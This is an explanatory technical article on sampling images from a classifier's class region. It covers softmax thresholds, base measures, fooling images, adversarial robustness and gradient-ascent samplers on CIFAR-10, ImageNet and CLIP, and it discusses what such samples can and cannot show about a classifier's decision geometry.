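# Sampling images from a classifier's class region, and what they reveal about its decision geometry

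## What is a class region, and why sample from it?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. The class region of a label is the set of all possible images to which the classifier gives that label a probability above a chosen threshold. For a good classifier, the "cat" region contains most photographs of cats, along with every other arrangement of pixels that gets a high enough cat probability. No one has a list of these other images, so researchers sample from the region and inspect or measure the samples to learn what kinds of images the classifier labels as cats and how those images are arranged among all possible images.

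### From pixels to confidence

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. Much of the work on class regions uses CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes as 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so one image is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. If each number is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the image is a point in pixel space, the cube [0,1]^D, where D = 3,072 for CIFAR-10. With the usual 256 brightness levels per value, this cube contains 256^3072 different images, a number with about 7,400 digits, and nearly all of them look like television static.

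The network turns the point x into ten raw scores, one per class, called logits. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, give the standard formula, which for ten classes reads

p(c|x) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₀)),

where z_c is the logit of class c. The ten results are positive and add up to 1. The classifier's decision is the class with the largest logit, and its confidence is the probability of that class. Only the gaps between logits count: adding 5 to all ten multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by the same amount and changes nothing.

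### The region and its names

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines the region for class c as all x in [0,1]^D with p(c|x) > p0, where p0 is the confidence threshold. The paper mostly uses p0 = 0.9 and calls the set the network's "perceptual manifold".

For a very simple model, one can write the region down. *Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron* (Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán, 2019) uses a linear model that computes a weighted sum of the pixel values and passes it through a logistic curve. Its region is the part of the cube on one side of a flat boundary, and raising p0 shifts the boundary without tilting it. A deep network's boundary curves in ways no one can write out, so the region has to be explored by search.

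Other papers use different names for the class region, and some of these names refer to different sets. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) uses "class manifold" for the same thing. *The inverse problem for neural networks* (2023) uses *preimage*, the general mathematical word for the inputs that a function sends to a given output. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the "superlevel set", where the probability is at least p, from the "level set", where it equals p exactly. The level set is normally a surface with one dimension fewer than pixel space, and the superlevel set is the solid region behind that surface.

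Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán's "inverse set" is narrower. It contains only natural-looking images that drive one neuron to an activation between two chosen values, so it excludes static by definition. When the neuron is the output unit for a class, the set contains natural-looking images whose scores for that class fall within a chosen high range.

### Threshold and logit scale

Whether an image lies in the region depends on the threshold p0 and on the differences between the logit z_c and the other classes' logits. Rearranging the softmax formula shows that an image lies in the region exactly when the sum of exp(z_j − z_c) over the other classes j is smaller than (1 − p0)/p0, which is 1/9 at p0 = 0.9.

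Take an image with a cat logit of 3 and zeros for the other nine classes. The sum is 9 × exp(−3), about 0.45, far above 1/9. The cat probability is 0.69 and the image is outside the region. Now double all ten logits. The cat logit is 6, the others are still zero, and the probability is 0.98. The image has entered the region although the classifier has not changed a single decision, on this image or on any other. (Against nine zeros, the cat logit has to reach about 2.2 for a threshold of 0.5, 4.4 for 0.9 and 6.8 for 0.99.)

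Multiplying all logits by one positive constant is a standard adjustment called temperature scaling. Mattei and Loureiro show that it is the only linear adjustment of the logits that leaves every decision unchanged. They also recall that the probabilities become equal as the constant shrinks towards zero, and that the winning class takes all the probability as the constant grows. With ten classes, each probability approaches 0.1 in the first case, so the region at p0 = 0.9 empties. In the second case, the region expands to include every image on which that class comes first. A class region can therefore be nearly anything from empty to the full set of images the classifier gives that label, depending on a constant that does not affect the classifier's accuracy.

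The effect is large. Salvatore and colleagues report that standard networks often have a confidence of 95% or more on the CIFAR-10 test images they classify correctly, while networks hardened against small malicious changes have 60 to 70%. At p0 = 0.9, the typical correctly classified photograph is therefore inside a standard network's region but outside a hardened network's. Comparing the two regions at a single threshold mixes differences in what the networks have learned with differences in how much confidence they assign.

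One could first rescale each network's logits by a constant, usually the one that makes its probabilities best fit a held-out set of labelled images. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which popularised this method, found that it spreads the probabilities out, as expected if the networks had been overconfident. But this makes the networks comparable only on photographs, and doesn't determine what their probabilities should be on the rest of pixel space. Varying the probability threshold is a simpler check. Fort and colleagues usually report results at 50% and sometimes repeat them at 25% and 75%.

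### What a test set leaves out

People usually test a classifier on photographs it has not seen. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test photographs, 1,000 per class. Those that score above p0 belong to the class region, but they are a tiny and unrepresentative part of it, limited to what somebody photographed and somebody else put into the collection. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán likewise argue that there are too few training images to characterise the input space, and that there may be none that excites a given neuron to the desired level. Real photographs are also full of incidental detail, so a high score does not show which part of the picture produced it.

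One reason to sample beyond the photographs is that the samples may expose spurious cues, which are features that correlate with a label in the data but aren't what the label means. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car classifier that relies on the highway in the background. It does well if the test photographs also show cars on highways, but later fails on a car in a field. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) describes two networks that both did well at a task involving glasses but relied on quite different spurious patterns, which their accuracy did not reveal.

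Such cues can be strange. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) cut CIFAR-10 test images down to 5% of their pixels, chosen to keep a particular network confident. One network still classified 94.8% of its reduced images correctly. A second network of the same design classified only 25.8% of those images correctly, so the first was relying largely on cues specific to it rather than on properties of the objects.

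A sample helps here when it shows the cue without the object. *DiG-IN* (2023) reports generated images that linked one neuron to sand. Earlier work had labelled that neuron spurious for the class "fiddler crab". Researchers can then test such a suspicion by intervention. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) reports that automatically painting spurious features into existing images changed the classifier's prediction.

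Samples may also reveal overconfidence. A ten-class softmax has no output for "none of these", so its ten probabilities sum to 1 for any input. *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits* (2025) shows that synthetic inputs far from the training data can get confident labels, and Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Neural Networks*, produced random-looking images with near-perfect scores. A user who takes high confidence as a sign of an ordinary input would be wrong about all of these.

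Finally, researchers sample from a class region to study its geometry: how large it is, how many independent directions it extends in, whether it is connected, and how close it comes to photographs of other things. Fort and colleagues link such measurements to how well a network generalises. Salvatore and colleagues find that the regions have far higher dimension than the sets of natural images they compare them with, and link their measurements to a well-known weakness of image classifiers.

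### Adversarial examples, robust accuracy and adversarial training

That weakness is the adversarial example, an image altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make the classifier label it wrongly. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They approximated the smallest change to an image that makes the network output a chosen wrong label while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. In one set of examples, an early ImageNet network labeled every altered picture an ostrich. On handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the digits barely readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, whereas none of the adversarial versions were classified correctly, though they remained easy to read. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples sit in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling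 around an image will mostly miss. An adversarial example need not lie in any class region, since it only has to change which class ranks first, which can happen at 40% confidence. Still, the closer the cat region is to a photograph of a dog, the smaller the change needed to move the photograph into that region.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under the strongest known perturbations within a set size limit. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255, so no colour value may move by more than 8 of its 255 steps. Nobody can try every perturbation within the limit, so RobustBench, the standard public leaderboard, runs a fixed set of attacks called AutoAttack and also accepts results from stronger attacks designed for a particular model. The published figure is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack could lower. One ordinary network tested by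 Salvatore and colleagues had an accuracy of 94.78% on clean images and a robust accuracy of 0%. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, tallied 98 networks from the leaderboard built to resist such attacks. Their robust accuracy averages 53.44%, and the best reaches 75.28%. The highest achievable robust accuracy is probably below 100%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people attacked images and estimated human performance at about 90%, because some of the images no longer fitted their original label.

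Adversarial training is the main way to raise robust accuracy. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes it as two opposing optimisations. The inner one looks for the allowed perturbation that most increases the loss on each image, and the outer one looks for the network weights that minimise the average of those worst-case losses. In the recipe of Bartoldson and colleagues, each training image gets a small random perturbation, then ten steps that each change every colour value by 2/255 in the direction that most increases the loss, with the total change clipped to 8/255. The network then trains on the resulting image. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 this way against their strongest attack. Adversarially trained networks are less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar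 architecture, by an average of 7.59 percentage points in Bunzel's count. The inner loop is close to being a sampler of class regions. Without the 8/255 limit, and aimed at a chosen class instead of away from the right one, it will move almost any starting image towards one that the network confidently assigns to that class.

Searching for adversarial examples means changing the classifier's label without visibly changing the image, whereas sampling a class region keeps the label fixed and lets the image change in any way. Balasubramanian and colleagues call the corresponding faults over-sensitivity and under-sensitivity, respectively, and a network can have both. They produced images that look like a Scottish terrier but that a standard network labelled "goose" with very high confidence.

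### Two questions

Samples from a class region are used to study both which images the classifier accepts and what shape the set of accepted images has, but they are better evidence for the first than for the second. A single image can show that the classifier accepts something. If it labels a picture of bare sand "fiddler crab" at 0.95, then sand is enough for that label, however the picture was found. Shape is a property of the whole set, and a few samples describe the whole set only as well as the procedure that picked them. For example, a procedure that starts from static and stops at the first image above 0.9 will return images from just inside the region's edge, on the side facing the static. The spread of those images and their distance from the starting point depend on that edge and the route taken as much as on the region. How common something is within the region is also a property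 of the whole set, so one image of sand can't show that most of the fiddler crab region is sand.

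## What does a representative sample represent?

Whether most images in the fiddler crab region show sand depends on how we count images. Two pictures of the same beach that differ by one brightness step in one pixel are separate points in pixel space, but we may or may not want to count them as two images. We must also decide whether an image that no camera has ever produced counts as much as a holiday photograph. A base measure μ specifies these choices by giving every image x a weight μ(x), independently of the classifier. A representative sample of the region for class c contains x with probability proportional to μ(x) if p(c|x) > p0, and never contains it otherwise. The phrase "a representative sample of the cat region" therefore has no definite meaning until μ is specified.

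Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, found no generally accepted definition of a representative sample. They start from 1979 surveys by the statisticians Kruskal and Mosteller, who identified six uses of the phrase. It could mean a miniature that keeps the population's proportions, a selection free of bias, a typical case, or a collection that covers every kind of member. It could also refer to a sampling method described later, or simply praise the data. A sample chosen for coverage, which Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard liken to Noah's Ark, has as many elephants as mice, while a miniature would have far more mice. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) calls representativeness a mutual property of a sample and a population. For a class region, the population is the region together with the weights on it.

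### Four ways to weight one region

Suppose a cat region contains just 10,000 images: 9,900 of static, 90 of blurry fur-coloured blobs and 10 photographs of cats. All the static scores between 0.90 and 0.95, and everything else scores higher. Cameras produce nine cat photographs for every blob and never produce static. A search that starts from static outside the region always meets other static first. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the weighting matters:

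| How images are weighted | Static | Blobs | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every image equally | 99% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| By how often they occur in the world | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| Equal numbers from each of the two confidence bands | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Whatever the search reaches first | 100% | 0% | 0% |

All four have counterparts in research on real classifiers. *OMNIINPUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) evaluates classifiers over all possible inputs with equal probability. *BAYES-TREX* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) combines a classifier with a distribution of realistic images. *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) adapts a method from physics that visits rare output levels as often as common ones. Salvatore and colleagues start from an image of uniform noise and apply projected gradient ascent, which raises the class probability in small steps while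 clipping pixel values to the allowed range. They stop at the first image whose class probability is above p0. They call this "random sampling" of the region but name no base measure.

Strictly speaking, only equal weight and natural weight are base measures. When a sampler takes equal numbers from each output level, an image's chance of selection depends on how many other images the classifier puts at the same level. This is easy to correct if one knows how many images each level holds. In the invented region, the lower band holds 9,900 images and the upper band 100, so weighting the lower and upper halves of the sample 99 to 1 restores the percentages for equal weight. In *OMNIINPUT*, Liu and colleagues make this correction for real networks. They have people score how well the samples at each output level fit the class, then weight the average scores by the output distribution, which is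 the number of possible inputs that give each output value.

Survey statisticians reached a similar solution. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, recount that early advocates of random sampling wanted every member of a population to have nearly the same chance of selection. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman applied the word "representative" to the sampling method instead of the sample. In the theory that grew from this work, the chances may be unequal as long as they are known, because statisticians can then use them to weight the results.

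The search samples don't meet this standard because Salvatore and colleagues do not give the probability that their procedure ends at any particular image. Without it, no one can reweight the samples to match equal weight or any other base measure. That probability depends on the starting noise, the step size, the stopping rule and the optimiser, as well as the classifier. For some networks, they had to change the optimiser or add noise or momentum to reach the region at all. They report that their samples vary more strongly in brightness than photographs do, and attribute this partly to the shape of the pixel cube and partly to the search, which tends to push features to extremes. Running the search more often would not help. According to *Sampling in Software Engineering Research*, no sample size can overcome bias in the sampling frame, the list or source from which the sample comes.

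### Why the classifier cannot supply the weights

The classifier itself might provide the distribution to sample from. Its cat logit for an image x is z_cat(x), and since exp(z_cat(x)) is always positive, we could sample images in proportion to it. *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) interprets logits this way, defining the joint density of an image x and a label c as exp(z_c(x))/Z, where Z is the constant that makes the total probability equal 1.

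But the classifier does not determine this density. The class probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding any function g(x) of the image to all ten logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, along with the decisions, the accuracy and the class region at every threshold. The density proportional to exp(z_c(x)), however, gains a factor of exp(g(x)). If g(x) is 20 times the average brightness of the image, the density of an all-white image relative to an all-black one rises by a factor of about 485 million. A sampler that follows this density would then return much brighter images, even though the classifier's probabilities are the same. The class probabilities therefore define a region but do not determine how samples should be distributed within it.

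Grathwohl and colleagues describe this as an extra degree of freedom in the logits, and they use it by also training the network to give real images a high density (energy-based training), which ordinary classifier training does not do. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) also notes that because the softmax removes the shift, training does not push it to relate systematically to what the image shows.

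This affects a common way of visualising classifiers, which is to change an image step by step to raise one raw logit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, argue that this search follows the density implicit in the logits, and that its images may therefore be of limited use for interpreting the classifier. They trained several versions of one network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and in one version they deliberately made the implicit density a worse match for the training images. They then raised class logits from random starting images and asked a separately trained network to label the results. It gave the intended label to 59% of the images from the ordinary network but only 16% of those from the altered one, although the two networks had fairly similar accuracies of 78.0% and 74.9%. The retraining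 also changed the class probabilities to some extent, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a logit shift, but it does show that two networks of similar accuracy can yield very different images.

Salvatore and colleagues avoid the shift problem by increasing the log-probability ln p(c|x) instead of the raw logit, because g(x) cancels in the log-probability. But Srinivas and Fleuret point out that gradients can be misleading in another way. Adding a small, rapid ripple, ε sin(mx), to the negative log-probability changes its value by at most ε, but can change its slope with respect to each pixel value by as much as mε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the slope can change by 10. Two networks can therefore give almost the same class probabilities for every image and still send a gradient search in different directions.

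Bayes' rule shows what is missing. For an image x and a class c,

p(x|c) = p(c|x) p(x) / p(c).

Here p(x|c) is how common image x is among images of class c, and p(x) is how common it is among all images. The class's overall share, p(c), is the same for every x, so p(x|c) is proportional to p(c|x)p(x). The classifier provides only p(c|x), so a base measure has to take the place of p(x). A photograph of a cat and a patch of static may both have a cat probability of 0.95. If such photographs are common and that patch of static never occurs, the difference in their p(x|c) comes entirely from p(x).

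The classifier determines which images can appear in the sample, but how often they appear depends almost entirely on the base measure p(x). At p0 = 0.9, p(c|x) lies between 0.9 and 1 for every image in the class region, so it can favour one image over another by a factor of at most 1.11, while p(x) can differ between images by many orders of magnitude.

Booth and colleagues use a form of Bayes' rule in which the user chooses both the distribution of images and the classifier confidence to look for. The chosen distribution need not match the one the classifier was trained on. If it leaves out a class altogether, any image drawn from it that the classifier confidently assigns to that class is a mistake.

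### Equal weight and static

Equal weight is the simplest choice, but it has a drastic effect on what the samples look like. Call a CIFAR-10 image smooth if every colour value lies within 0.1 of its left neighbour's value for the same colour. Each row has 31 such neighbouring pairs, and there are 32 rows and three colours, which makes 32 × 3 × 31 = 2,976 pairs. The leftmost value in each row is free. Each later value must fall in a window at most 0.2 wide, wherever its neighbour lies. Smooth images therefore fill at most 0.2^2976 of pixel space, or about 10^-2080. (This is the reference's own calculation.)

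Real photographs break this rule at the edges of objects, but allowing one pair in ten to break it raises the bound only to about 10^-1450. There are roughly 10^5300 smooth images, though rough ones vastly outnumber them.

Suppose that the cat region fills a share V of pixel space. Smooth images can make up at most 10^-2080/V of the region. Even if the classifier gave a high cat probability to only one image in 10^1000, at most one in 10^1080 equally weighted samples from its region would be smooth. For half the samples to be smooth, V could be no larger than 2 × 10^-2080, so the classifier would have to reject almost every rough image. Otherwise, equally weighted samples will look like noise, even if the classifier is excellent on photographs.

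The noise is still informative, because a classifier need not assign it to a class with high confidence. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained CIFAR-10 networks to give all ten classes equal probability on noise. Half of the noise images were uniform static and half were training photographs with shuffled pixels, all blurred. An ordinary network gave its top class an average probability of 0.825 on such images. Noise training lowered this to 0.100, the minimum possible with ten classes, while the test error stayed at 8.87%.

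When Hein and colleagues searched near the noise images for inputs with higher confidence, however, the average for the noise-trained network rose to 0.985. They had to train another network on the results of such searches to bring the average down to 0.112, and that network's test error was slightly lower, at 8.44%. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) presents a method that can mathematically guarantee that no image within a set distance of a uniform noise image gets a confidence above 11% in a ten-class task. The method adds two explicit models of how common images are, one for the training data and one for other images, which in effect gives the classifier a version of the missing p(x). Where the model for other images dominates, the class probabilities become nearly equal.

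A class region can contain noise even if the classifier gives low confidence to every noise image tested. If 10,000 random noise images all score below p0, one can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such images lie in the region. This bound is still far above 10^-2080. Even a network trained to reject noise may therefore have a region that is almost entirely noise when every image counts equally. Equally weighted samples from two classifiers will probably both be noise, so estimating how much of pixel space each region fills is a more useful way to compare them.

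### Choosing between equal and natural weight

The main argument for giving every possible image equal weight is that the sample then doesn't depend on which images people selected. A classifier in use may receive images quite different from the photographs people collect. In *OMNIINPUT*, Liu and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose camera picks up a noise-like pattern that an attacker designed to interfere with recognizing stop signs. They argue that without prior knowledge of the inputs, all possible inputs should count equally. Equal weight also makes classifiers easier to compare, since those with the same input format have the same number of possible images.

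The argument is stronger for unexpected inputs than for hostile ones. An attacker searches for an image that works rather than drawing images at random, and needs only one. If only one image in 10^3000 would fool the car, weighting all images equally would make the danger look negligible, but a gradient search might find such an image in seconds. For hostile inputs, samples from a search like the attacker's are more relevant than equally weighted samples.

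Equal weight also depends on how images are represented. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that a grid of pixel values is only one way to represent an image. An invertible change of representation keeps all the information, and each image's correct label should stay the same. But the change stretches some parts of the space and squeezes others, which changes the densities. Under weak assumptions, for any given distribution there is an invertible change that makes it uniform.

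A uniform sample of images depends on how brightness is measured. Image files commonly store something close to the square root of the light's intensity. If all stored values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the average stored value in a random image of CIFAR-10 size will be very close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.005. If all light intensities are equally likely instead, the average stored value will be very close to 0.67. Both rules can be described as giving every image equal weight, but they produce sets of images that practically never overlap. Counting possible image files removes the ambiguity, but only by accepting the brightness levels that the file format's designers chose.

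Natural weight can be justified more directly, because it reflects the images the classifier is used on. The developers of a phone app that labels users' photographs want to know how often a confident "cat" label is wrong on those photographs, and a naturally weighted sample of the cat region would give them an estimate. Booth and colleagues make this case with a classifier that distinguishes corgis from bread. One can alter an arbitrary image until the classifier gives both labels a probability of 0.5, but such an image reveals little about the classifier's typical behaviour because it is extremely unlikely to occur in practice.

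Nobody knows the natural distribution of images. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) states that a sample cannot be shown to be representative of a population whose distribution is unknown. There is also no single natural distribution, since a phone app and a hospital scanner receive very different images. Researchers therefore use substitutes. Booth and colleagues defined a distribution by hand for computer-rendered scenes, and for digits and clothing they used image generators trained on existing collections. These generators reintroduce the human selection that equal weight was meant to avoid.

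Natural weight can also exclude part of the class region from the sample. An image with zero weight will never appear in the sample, whatever its class probability. If the chosen distribution gives static zero weight, the sample will contain no static, even if the classifier labels all static "cat" with 99% confidence.

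## What does gradient ascent from noise find?

For most classifiers, gradient ascent from noise produces a picture that still looks like static to a person. Researchers have studied such pictures since 2015, at first with search methods that did not need gradients.

### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, coined the term "fooling images" for pictures that people cannot recognise but that a network assigns to a class with near certainty. They had hoped that searching for high class probabilities would produce recognisable objects. They worked with LeNet, which classifies the 28 by 28 pixel handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, and AlexNet, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

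Nguyen and colleagues mainly used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the best image found so far for each class. In each round, it picks one of these images, changes it at random and runs the network on the result. The new image replaces the current best for any class in which it scores higher. They represented images in two ways. In the direct encoding, each pixel value starts at random and mutates independently. In the indirect encoding, a small network computes each pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetry and repetition. The indirect encoding can produce recognisable pictures. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had used it to breed images of familiar things, and AlexNet's top label often fitted the name the visitors had chosen.

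On digits, both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, with images that looked nothing like digits. On ImageNet, the indirect encoding reached a median of 88.11%, about the same as the 86.7% that AlexNet gives to photographs it classifies correctly. These images often contained a fragment of the right object, such as red stitching on white for "baseball" or orange on blue for "starfish". People can often see why the network chose a label once they are told it, but would not have guessed it from the image. The direct encoding did much worse on ImageNet, with a median of 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although it passed 99% for 45 classes.

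That low figure was due more to the search than to the network. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the experiment with the original 8,000 tries per class and got a similar median, 25.89%. With 50,000 tries, the median rose to 99.91%. AlexNet classifies some static with high confidence for most classes, but the 2015 search stopped too early to find it. The longer search also reached a median of 79.51% on ResNet-50, a later network of the same general type, and 99.49% on ViT-B/16, which uses the newer transformer design. A search's failure to enter a class region is therefore only weak evidence about what the region contains.

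Nguyen and colleagues also tried gradient ascent, starting from the average ImageNet photograph plus very faint noise and following the gradient of the class probability until it reached 99.99%. Most of the results were unrecognisable, but they looked different from the evolved images. When the researchers also shrank the image slightly towards the average photograph at every step, the results were easier to recognise, and their average confidence was still 98.6%. AlexNet's regions therefore contain wallpaper-like patterns, static, and blurry hints of objects, all with very high confidence. Which of these a researcher finds depends on the search method.

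They favour the explanation that a classifier only has to separate the classes from one another. Its boundaries divide all of pixel space, so the region assigned to a class may be far larger than the small part that contains its training photographs.

### The sampler, step by step

In a later survey, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write the basic update as

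x_{t+1} = x_t + ε ∂a(x_t)/∂x_t,

where a is the network output to be raised and ε is the step size. The gradient ∂a/∂x holds one number per pixel value, giving the rate at which a changes as that value increases.

Salvatore and colleagues use this update with a = ln p(c|x), starting from uniform noise and clipping after each step. They check the class probability before every step and stop when it reaches p0 or when they hit a step limit. A starting image that is already in the region is therefore returned unchanged.

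The softmax formula shows what each step does. Differentiating ln p(c|x) gives

∇ln p_c = (1 − p_c) × (∇z_c − the average of ∇z_j over the other classes),

where the average weights each other class by its current probability. The step raises the logit of class c and lowers the logits of its rivals, above all the strongest one. The factor 1 − p_c shrinks the steps as confidence grows, to a tenth of their full size at 0.9.

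The logarithm matters at the start of the search because the gradient of the probability is p_c times the gradient of its logarithm. If the classifier gives some static a "horse" probability of 0.001, a search on the probability begins with steps a thousand times smaller than a search on the log-probability with the same ε.

### What the images look like

Salvatore and colleagues ran this sampler on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. They display one image per class for four of the networks, with robust accuracies of 0%, 43.21%, 60.04% and 71.07%. Every image from the first two is unrecognisable, so a network can correctly classify 43% of photographs under attack and still classify static-like pictures as each of the ten classes. Salvatore and colleagues single out only five of the forty images as recognisable: a dog and a horse from the 60.04% network, and a dog, a horse and a deer from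 the 71.07% network. They knew the labels when they judged the images, which makes a class much easier to see, as the baseball and starfish images showed.

Their ImageNet samples, covering nine classes and 13 networks, improve similarly but don't reach the same quality. Ordinary networks yield fine-grained noise, while highly robust ones yield textures, patches of consistent colour and parts of objects.

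The samples show only the part of each region that the search reaches first, so they don't establish that robust networks have regions full of horses and ordinary networks have regions full of static. The sampling procedure also differed between the two kinds of network, because the searches that needed added noise or momentum were mostly on the more robust ones.

### Why the end looks like the start

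For a linear classifier whose class region lies beyond a flat boundary, the gradient has the same direction everywhere. If no pixel value needs clipping, the search therefore moves each starting image straight to the boundary and stops. If the boundary is a distance of 1 away and the change is spread evenly over all 3,072 values, each value moves by 1/√3072, or about 0.018, which is less than 5 of the 255 brightness steps. The starting static varies by about 0.29 from value to value, so the finished image will still look like static, whatever other images the region contains.

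Deep networks have curved boundaries, but the same thing happens whenever the region comes close to static, because the search can reach the region without moving far enough to remove the static. Salvatore and colleagues find that searches travel further for more robust networks, so those searches can change the static more. A noisy result is therefore good evidence that the region comes near random noise, but much weaker evidence about what else the region contains.

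The sampler's images may well look much like an equally weighted sample of the region, which would probably be noise too. Stopping at the edge also does little harm in so many dimensions. If the region were a ball in 3,072 dimensions, only about four parts in a hundred trillion of its volume would lie more than 1% of the radius below the surface, so nearly all equally weighted samples would also be close to the edge. But this resemblance isn't enough for measuring the region's shape, because the sampler favours, by an unknown amount, the parts of the edge that its paths from static happen to hit.

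In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe an update that comes closer to true sampling. It adds two terms to the gradient of ln p(c|x): the gradient of ln p(x), which brings in a base measure, and fresh random noise at every step. If every image has equal weight, the p(x) term is zero inside the cube, so the noise is the only addition. The noise keeps the image moving, and with suitable step sizes and a long enough run, the image's chance of being in a given place approximately follows the chosen weights. Stopping at the first image above p0 prevents this, because the run ends before the image can move around inside the region and lose its dependence on the start.

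Searches from blank canvases show that the starting image strongly affects what a search finds. SPOOF, the method that gives the 2025 paper its title, starts with an all-black image. It sets one colour value of one random pixel to a random level, keeps the change if the class probability rises, and repeats this 50,000 times. Gupta and colleagues reached a median confidence of 99.61% on ViT-B/16 after changing 3.62% of the pixels, and 98.02% on ResNet-50 after changing 1.25%. White canvases worked nearly as well, and canvases of random pixels worked worst. So ViT-B/16's regions contain both dense static and almost empty black images at about 99.5% confidence, but a gradient search that starts from static and stops at the first success would be very unlikely to find the black ones.

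### CLIP and the gibberish prompt

Salvatore and colleagues also sampled from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. CLIP has no fixed list of classes. It turns an image and a text each into a list of numbers and compares the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The region for "a photo of a bedroom" is the set of images whose similarity to that text exceeds a threshold, which Salvatore and colleagues set at 0.6.

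All the samples shown look like noise, including those for a control prompt, "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg", which describes nothing. So a search can reach a similarity of 0.6 whether or not the text has any meaning, which supports the claim that high similarity need not reflect anything a person could see in the image. But because the procedure returns noise for meaningless text too, the noisy "bedroom" samples can't show that CLIP has a poor concept of a bedroom. Other searches do obtain natural-looking images from CLIP.

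The threshold of 0.6 is also a problem because it is far above the average score of real photographs. In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) measured how closely real photographs match their texts in an open version of CLIP. ImageNet photographs had an average similarity of 0.27 to "a photo of a" followed by the class name. Photographs from Flickr30k, a collection with several captions per picture, averaged 0.34 against their combined captions. A blank white canvas scored 0.18 against the ImageNet texts, so the ImageNet photographs averaged only about 0.09 above a blank canvas and 0.33 below the threshold.

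*Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023) traces these low scores to the "modality gap", a systematic mismatch between CLIP's lists of numbers for images and for texts. The gap limits how well a natural image can match even a perfect caption. This doesn't harm the classification of photographs, because CLIP picks the label that matches best, and a bedroom photograph that scores 0.3 may still match "bedroom" better than any other label. But a region that begins at 0.6 excludes practically all photographs of bedrooms, so its samples could hardly have looked like one. They show what kinds of images score far above photographs. A region that begins near 0.3 would include photographs, and could also be compared with how CLIP actually classifies them.

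It would let in nearly blank images as well. In the same study, Gupta and colleagues searched for images matching each of the 1,000 ImageNet texts, changing one random colour value at a time as in SPOOF. They counted a success when the finished image matched its own text better than the other 999. The starting canvas decided the outcome:

| Starting canvas | Average similarity before | Average similarity after | Success rate |
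|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.176 | 0.331 | 94.1% |
| Black | 0.189 | 0.260 | 35.3% |
| Random noise | 0.156 | 0.165 | 0.1% |

Starting from white, the search changed only 0.29% of the colour values on average and ended with a higher similarity than real photographs have. From noise, it did no better than chance. However, Salvatore and colleagues started from noise and reached a similarity of 0.6, using gradients and Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel value. The last row alone therefore doesn't show that images near random noise can't match a text in CLIP.

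### Thresholds and missing cases

The search stops at p0 = 0.9, which is below an ordinary classifier's typical confidence on photographs and above a robust classifier's. In log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), this threshold is 2.20. A typical photograph has log-odds of 2.94 on an ordinary classifier (95% confidence) and 0.62 on a robust one (65% confidence). The search therefore stops 0.75 below a typical photograph's log-odds on an ordinary classifier and 1.58 above them on a robust one.

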